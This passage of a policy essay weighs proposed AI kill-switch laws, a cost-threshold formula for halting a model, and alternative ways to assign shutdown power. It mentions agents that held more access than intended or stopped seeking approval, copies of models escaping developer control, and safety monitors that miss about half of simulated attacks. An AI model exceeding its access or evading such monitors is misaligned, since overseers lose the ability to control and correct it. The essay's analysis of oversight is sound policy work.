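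A switch built into hardware would be a much bigger target for attackers. In 2024 the think tank CNAS proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Such chips could stop a copy of an AI system that its developer had lost control of. But an attacker who disabled the licensing system might stop every machine that relied on it, including the hospital's.

CyberScoop's commentary also suggests that foreign governments would not want American agents that American companies must be able to switch off. The withdrawal of Fable 5 had already raised that worry among foreign customers. A law with clear conditions might reassure them more than leaving things as they are.

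Other critics think a switch would encourage false confidence. Andrellos Mitchell, an attorney, told TechRound that the idea assumes a central point of control that AI doesn't have, because people copy and modify model weights. Mitchell would prefer independent, real-time audits with enforceable findings. SC Media's *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* objects that the model will already have acted by the time anyone uses the switch. It traces the 2026 incidents to agents that had more access than anyone intended. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues for testing, security by design and resilience instead.

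These measures would prevent more harm than a switch, but they don't replace one. The faulty update in the running example changed what the agents did with access they already had, and withdrawing the hosted version would still stop the update. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security argues roughly this in ITPro, saying that a kill switch wouldn't make AI secure but would set an emergency baseline for developers.

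Drills would show how much AI a shutdown switch fails to stop. ControlAI suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. If the authority published a list of the systems that kept running, it would make it clear that the switch doesn't stop everything. Even five minutes could be dangerous in a hospital that hadn't prepared, so it would make sense to start by shutting down one service at a time.

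A central authority would also know less than sector regulators about the consequences of stopping. A security official may understand what the model did wrong but not know which drugs a hospital must order before midnight. The Food and Drug Administration's recall rules already require officials to weigh such consequences. One reply is to let the central authority decide whether the model must stop and let sector regulators decide who needs extra time. But the danger would continue wherever regulators granted extra time, as with the Pentagon's exemptions for Claude.

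### How likely must the danger be?

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a kill switch could do economic harm "if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards".

Suppose officials can stop one widely used model for a day. The halt causes a loss C whether or not the suspected danger is real. If the danger is real, the halt also prevents a loss L, which excludes any harm it comes too late to stop. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the halt is worth ordering when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C ÷ L.

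Suppose 100,000 organisations depend on the model and a halt would cost each of them $1,000, so C is $100 million. Suppose also that the danger threatens $2 billion of damage and the halt would come in time to prevent half of it, so L is $1 billion. That is within the range Jackson takes from earlier work, in which plausible AI incidents cost from millions to billions of dollars. The threshold is then 10%, so a halt is worth ordering even if the danger is nine times as likely to be false as real.

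The next table changes only how much the organisations depend on the model, and how much of the harm the halt prevents.

| State of the organisations | Loss for each in a day | Cost of the halt | Threshold if the halt avoids $1 billion | Threshold if it avoids $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier version takes over | $200 | $20 million | 2% | 4% |
| Staff do the work by hand | $1,000 | $100 million | 10% | 20% |
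| Few staff remember how | $4,000 | $400 million | 40% | 80% |
| Nobody can do the work | $8,000 | $800 million | 80% | Never worth ordering |

As organisations lose the ability to work without the model, officials need to be much surer of the danger before they stop it. In the bottom row, they would need to be at least 80% sure, and they are unlikely to be that sure on the first evening. Greater dependence can also increase the harm a faulty model does, because the model does more of the work. If the cost of stopping and the loss avoided both grew eightfold, the threshold would stay at 10%. It rises when companies are quicker to dismiss the people who could take over than to give the model dangerous tasks.

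The right-hand column shows the effect of a halt that comes late or misses many copies. The top row is the most encouraging because it shows how much fallbacks help. A hospital that keeps an earlier version ready protects itself and makes it easier for officials to act on weak evidence.

The same arithmetic explains why owners may wait too long. Suppose a withdrawal would cost the developer $30 million in refunds and lost customers, and it expects to pay for only $60 million of the harm the halt would avoid. Its threshold is then 50%. Between 10% and 50%, the halt is worth ordering, but the developer has no financial reason to order it.

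An authority that halted models with exactly a 10% chance of being dangerous would, on average, raise nine false alarms for each real danger. It would look incompetent even though it was following the rule correctly. After a few false alarms, companies might obey more slowly and officials might wait for certainty before ordering a halt.

The calculation also leaves out deaths, which could occur whether or not AI is halted, and it doesn't work for the largest catastrophes. If L is the end of humanity, the threshold is close to zero and almost any suspicion would justify a halt. ControlAI cites AI company leaders who put the chance of extinction at 10–25%, but a general estimate doesn't show that a particular model is dangerous now. An authority would need a minimum standard of evidence about the specific system, however large the feared loss.

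### Other ways to arrange the power

Ryoji Morii, founder of Insynergy, told TechRound that putting a shutdown power in too few hands invites abuse, while spreading it among too many makes it useless when it matters most. The main alternatives to a single authority differ in how they divide the power.

| Who decides | Speed | Accuracy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public authority | Hours, once it knows the cause | Can compare reports from every industry, but knows less about each | One official answers for the decision |
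| The developer | Minutes | Knows the model but not its effects | Weak, because it judges its own product |
| An automatic rule | Seconds | Depends on the signal | Public debate beforehand, but nobody decides on the night |
| A judge | About a day | Hears both sides, but may lack technical evidence | Strong, with written reasons |
| Sector regulators under a shared trigger | As slow as the slowest regulator | Best at judging the consequences | Clear within each industry |
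| A coordinator without powers | Minutes to call, perhaps days to persuade | Good at connecting reports | Unclear, since others give the orders |

Senator Kennedy's bill would leave the power to halt AI with developers. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has shown how quickly a developer can act. An AI monitor alerts its staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it is easier to catch an attack that has already been studied. Monitoring still misses a great deal. Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed the same half in all ten runs and caught only eight attacks every time.

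In the longer term, OpenAI aims for severe problems to trigger shutdown without human involvement. Governments could similarly write orders in advance that take effect when a certain signal appears. Stock market circuit-breakers work this way, but they rely on a share index that everyone can see. There is no public measure of whether agents have stopped asking for approval, so an AI circuit-breaker would depend on each company's monitors. An attacker who learned the trigger could also set it off. Automatic orders are therefore best for short pauses, where a false alarm does little harm. SC Media's commentary proposes the smallest version, which cuts off one agent's access as soon as its behaviour breaks policy.

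Requiring a judge's approval before a halt would be the best protection against abuse, but waiting a day for approval would take too long for the bank. A judge could instead review the order after it takes effect, as with bank supervisors' temporary orders. If a halt lapsed after three days unless a judge extended it, officials could act quickly but would soon have to produce their evidence.

Under a shared trigger, one agency would formally find that a named model was unsafe, which would activate every regulator's emergency powers at once. Each regulator could then apply what it knows about its own sector. The hospital's regulator might let the agent continue with a pharmacist checking each order, while the bank's supervisor stopped payments completely. But the trigger would not give regulators new powers, and none of the regulators in the example can give orders to the developer or to the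 hospital's software firm. Congress would have to fill those gaps, and the simplest way would be to give one agency power over developers.

A coordinator with no power to give orders could start work immediately. The effort to fix the Year 2000 computer bug suggests that such a person can get competitors and regulators to share information, which would help most with detection and attribution. This approach fails if a developer refuses to cooperate.

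Combining the designs would usually leave a central authority little to do. In the running example, a limit in the bank's own systems would hold the strange payments. A coordinator would link the payments to the hospital's drug orders and call the developer, which would probably restore the old version itself. Homeland Security would need to issue an order only if the developer refused, and it would then have three days to convince a judge.
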